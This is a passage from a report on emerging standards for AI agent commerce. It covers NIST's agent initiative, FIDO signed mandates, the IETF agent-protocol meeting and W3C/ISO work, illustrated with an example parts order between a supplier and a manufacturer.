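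The manufacturer might also deny that it authorised the order. Google's payments protocol addresses this with signed mandates. Google is transferring the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys. According to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*, the alliance plans specifications for proving what a user instructed, which agent acted and within what limits. With such proof, the supplier could show that the manufacturer had approved an order for 500 parts, but the two companies could still disagree about the delivery date.

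Participants in the NIST workshop also called for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and on when a company must report an incident. For the parts order, the contract could require the supplier to report a faulty stock figure within an hour and keep the relevant logs for a year. The supplier would need similar terms with the companies that provide its agent and model, since they may hold some of those logs.

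### What public bodies have published

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) aims to support industry-written standards, help open-source protocols and fund research into agent security and identity. NIST organises meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines. Its work so far consists of documents and plans.

| Work | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information on agent security | January 2026 | Comments closed in March |
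| Concept paper on agent identity and authorisation | February 2026 | Published; more than 600 responses |
| Ten practices for incidents in training and evaluation | October 2026 | Published; voluntary |
| Ten principles for agent identity | October 2026 | Published as a blog post |
| Report on the May workshop on AI incidents | November 2026 | Published |
| Practice guide on agent identity, with working examples | No date | Planned |
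| AI update to NIST's general guidance on incidents | No date | Planned |

(The titles of some recent documents say "super intelligence" where earlier ones said "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes this to an executive order that changed the term for federal agencies.)

None of the published documents defines a message format or a test of whether two agents can work together, although interoperability is one of the initiative's stated aims. The ten identity principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) come closest to the needs of the parts trade. They would make each agent traceable to whoever launched it and keep its access temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all of them. The guidance is voluntary, so Mondaq's commentary goes too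 far in saying that the initiative turns agent risk into a compliance obligation.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's core protocols, is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 it held a meeting in Vienna on whether to form a working group for agent communication. Forkast describes the proposal as a protocol for long, two-way sessions between agents, to be coordinated with MCP and A2A. MCP removed its own sessions five days after the meeting, but the two designs don't necessarily conflict. Agents may need a lasting connection for work that takes days, even if they don't need one for a stock lookup.

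Hayes (2026), in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability*, reports broad support for a group but a vote of 124 to 38 against the proposed scope. Hayes also writes that the IETF had chartered the group, but the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) don't support this. They describe the show of hands as non-binding and show that the decision was left to a mailing list. At the same conference, the IETF declined to charter a separate group on how agents find each other.

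Some of the ideas already appear in Internet-Drafts, which can look official to outsiders. One example is *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2026). Individuals can submit a draft without the IETF's endorsement, so a supplier that claims to follow one is not following an IETF standard.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are also working on AI. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds that the W3C's work overlaps less with the IETF's than their descriptions suggest. Neither the W3C nor ISO appears to have published a standard for exchanges between AI agents. For now, a manufacturer that wants to test a supplier's agent therefore has to rely on the protocol projects' own kits and on behaviour tests it writes itself.
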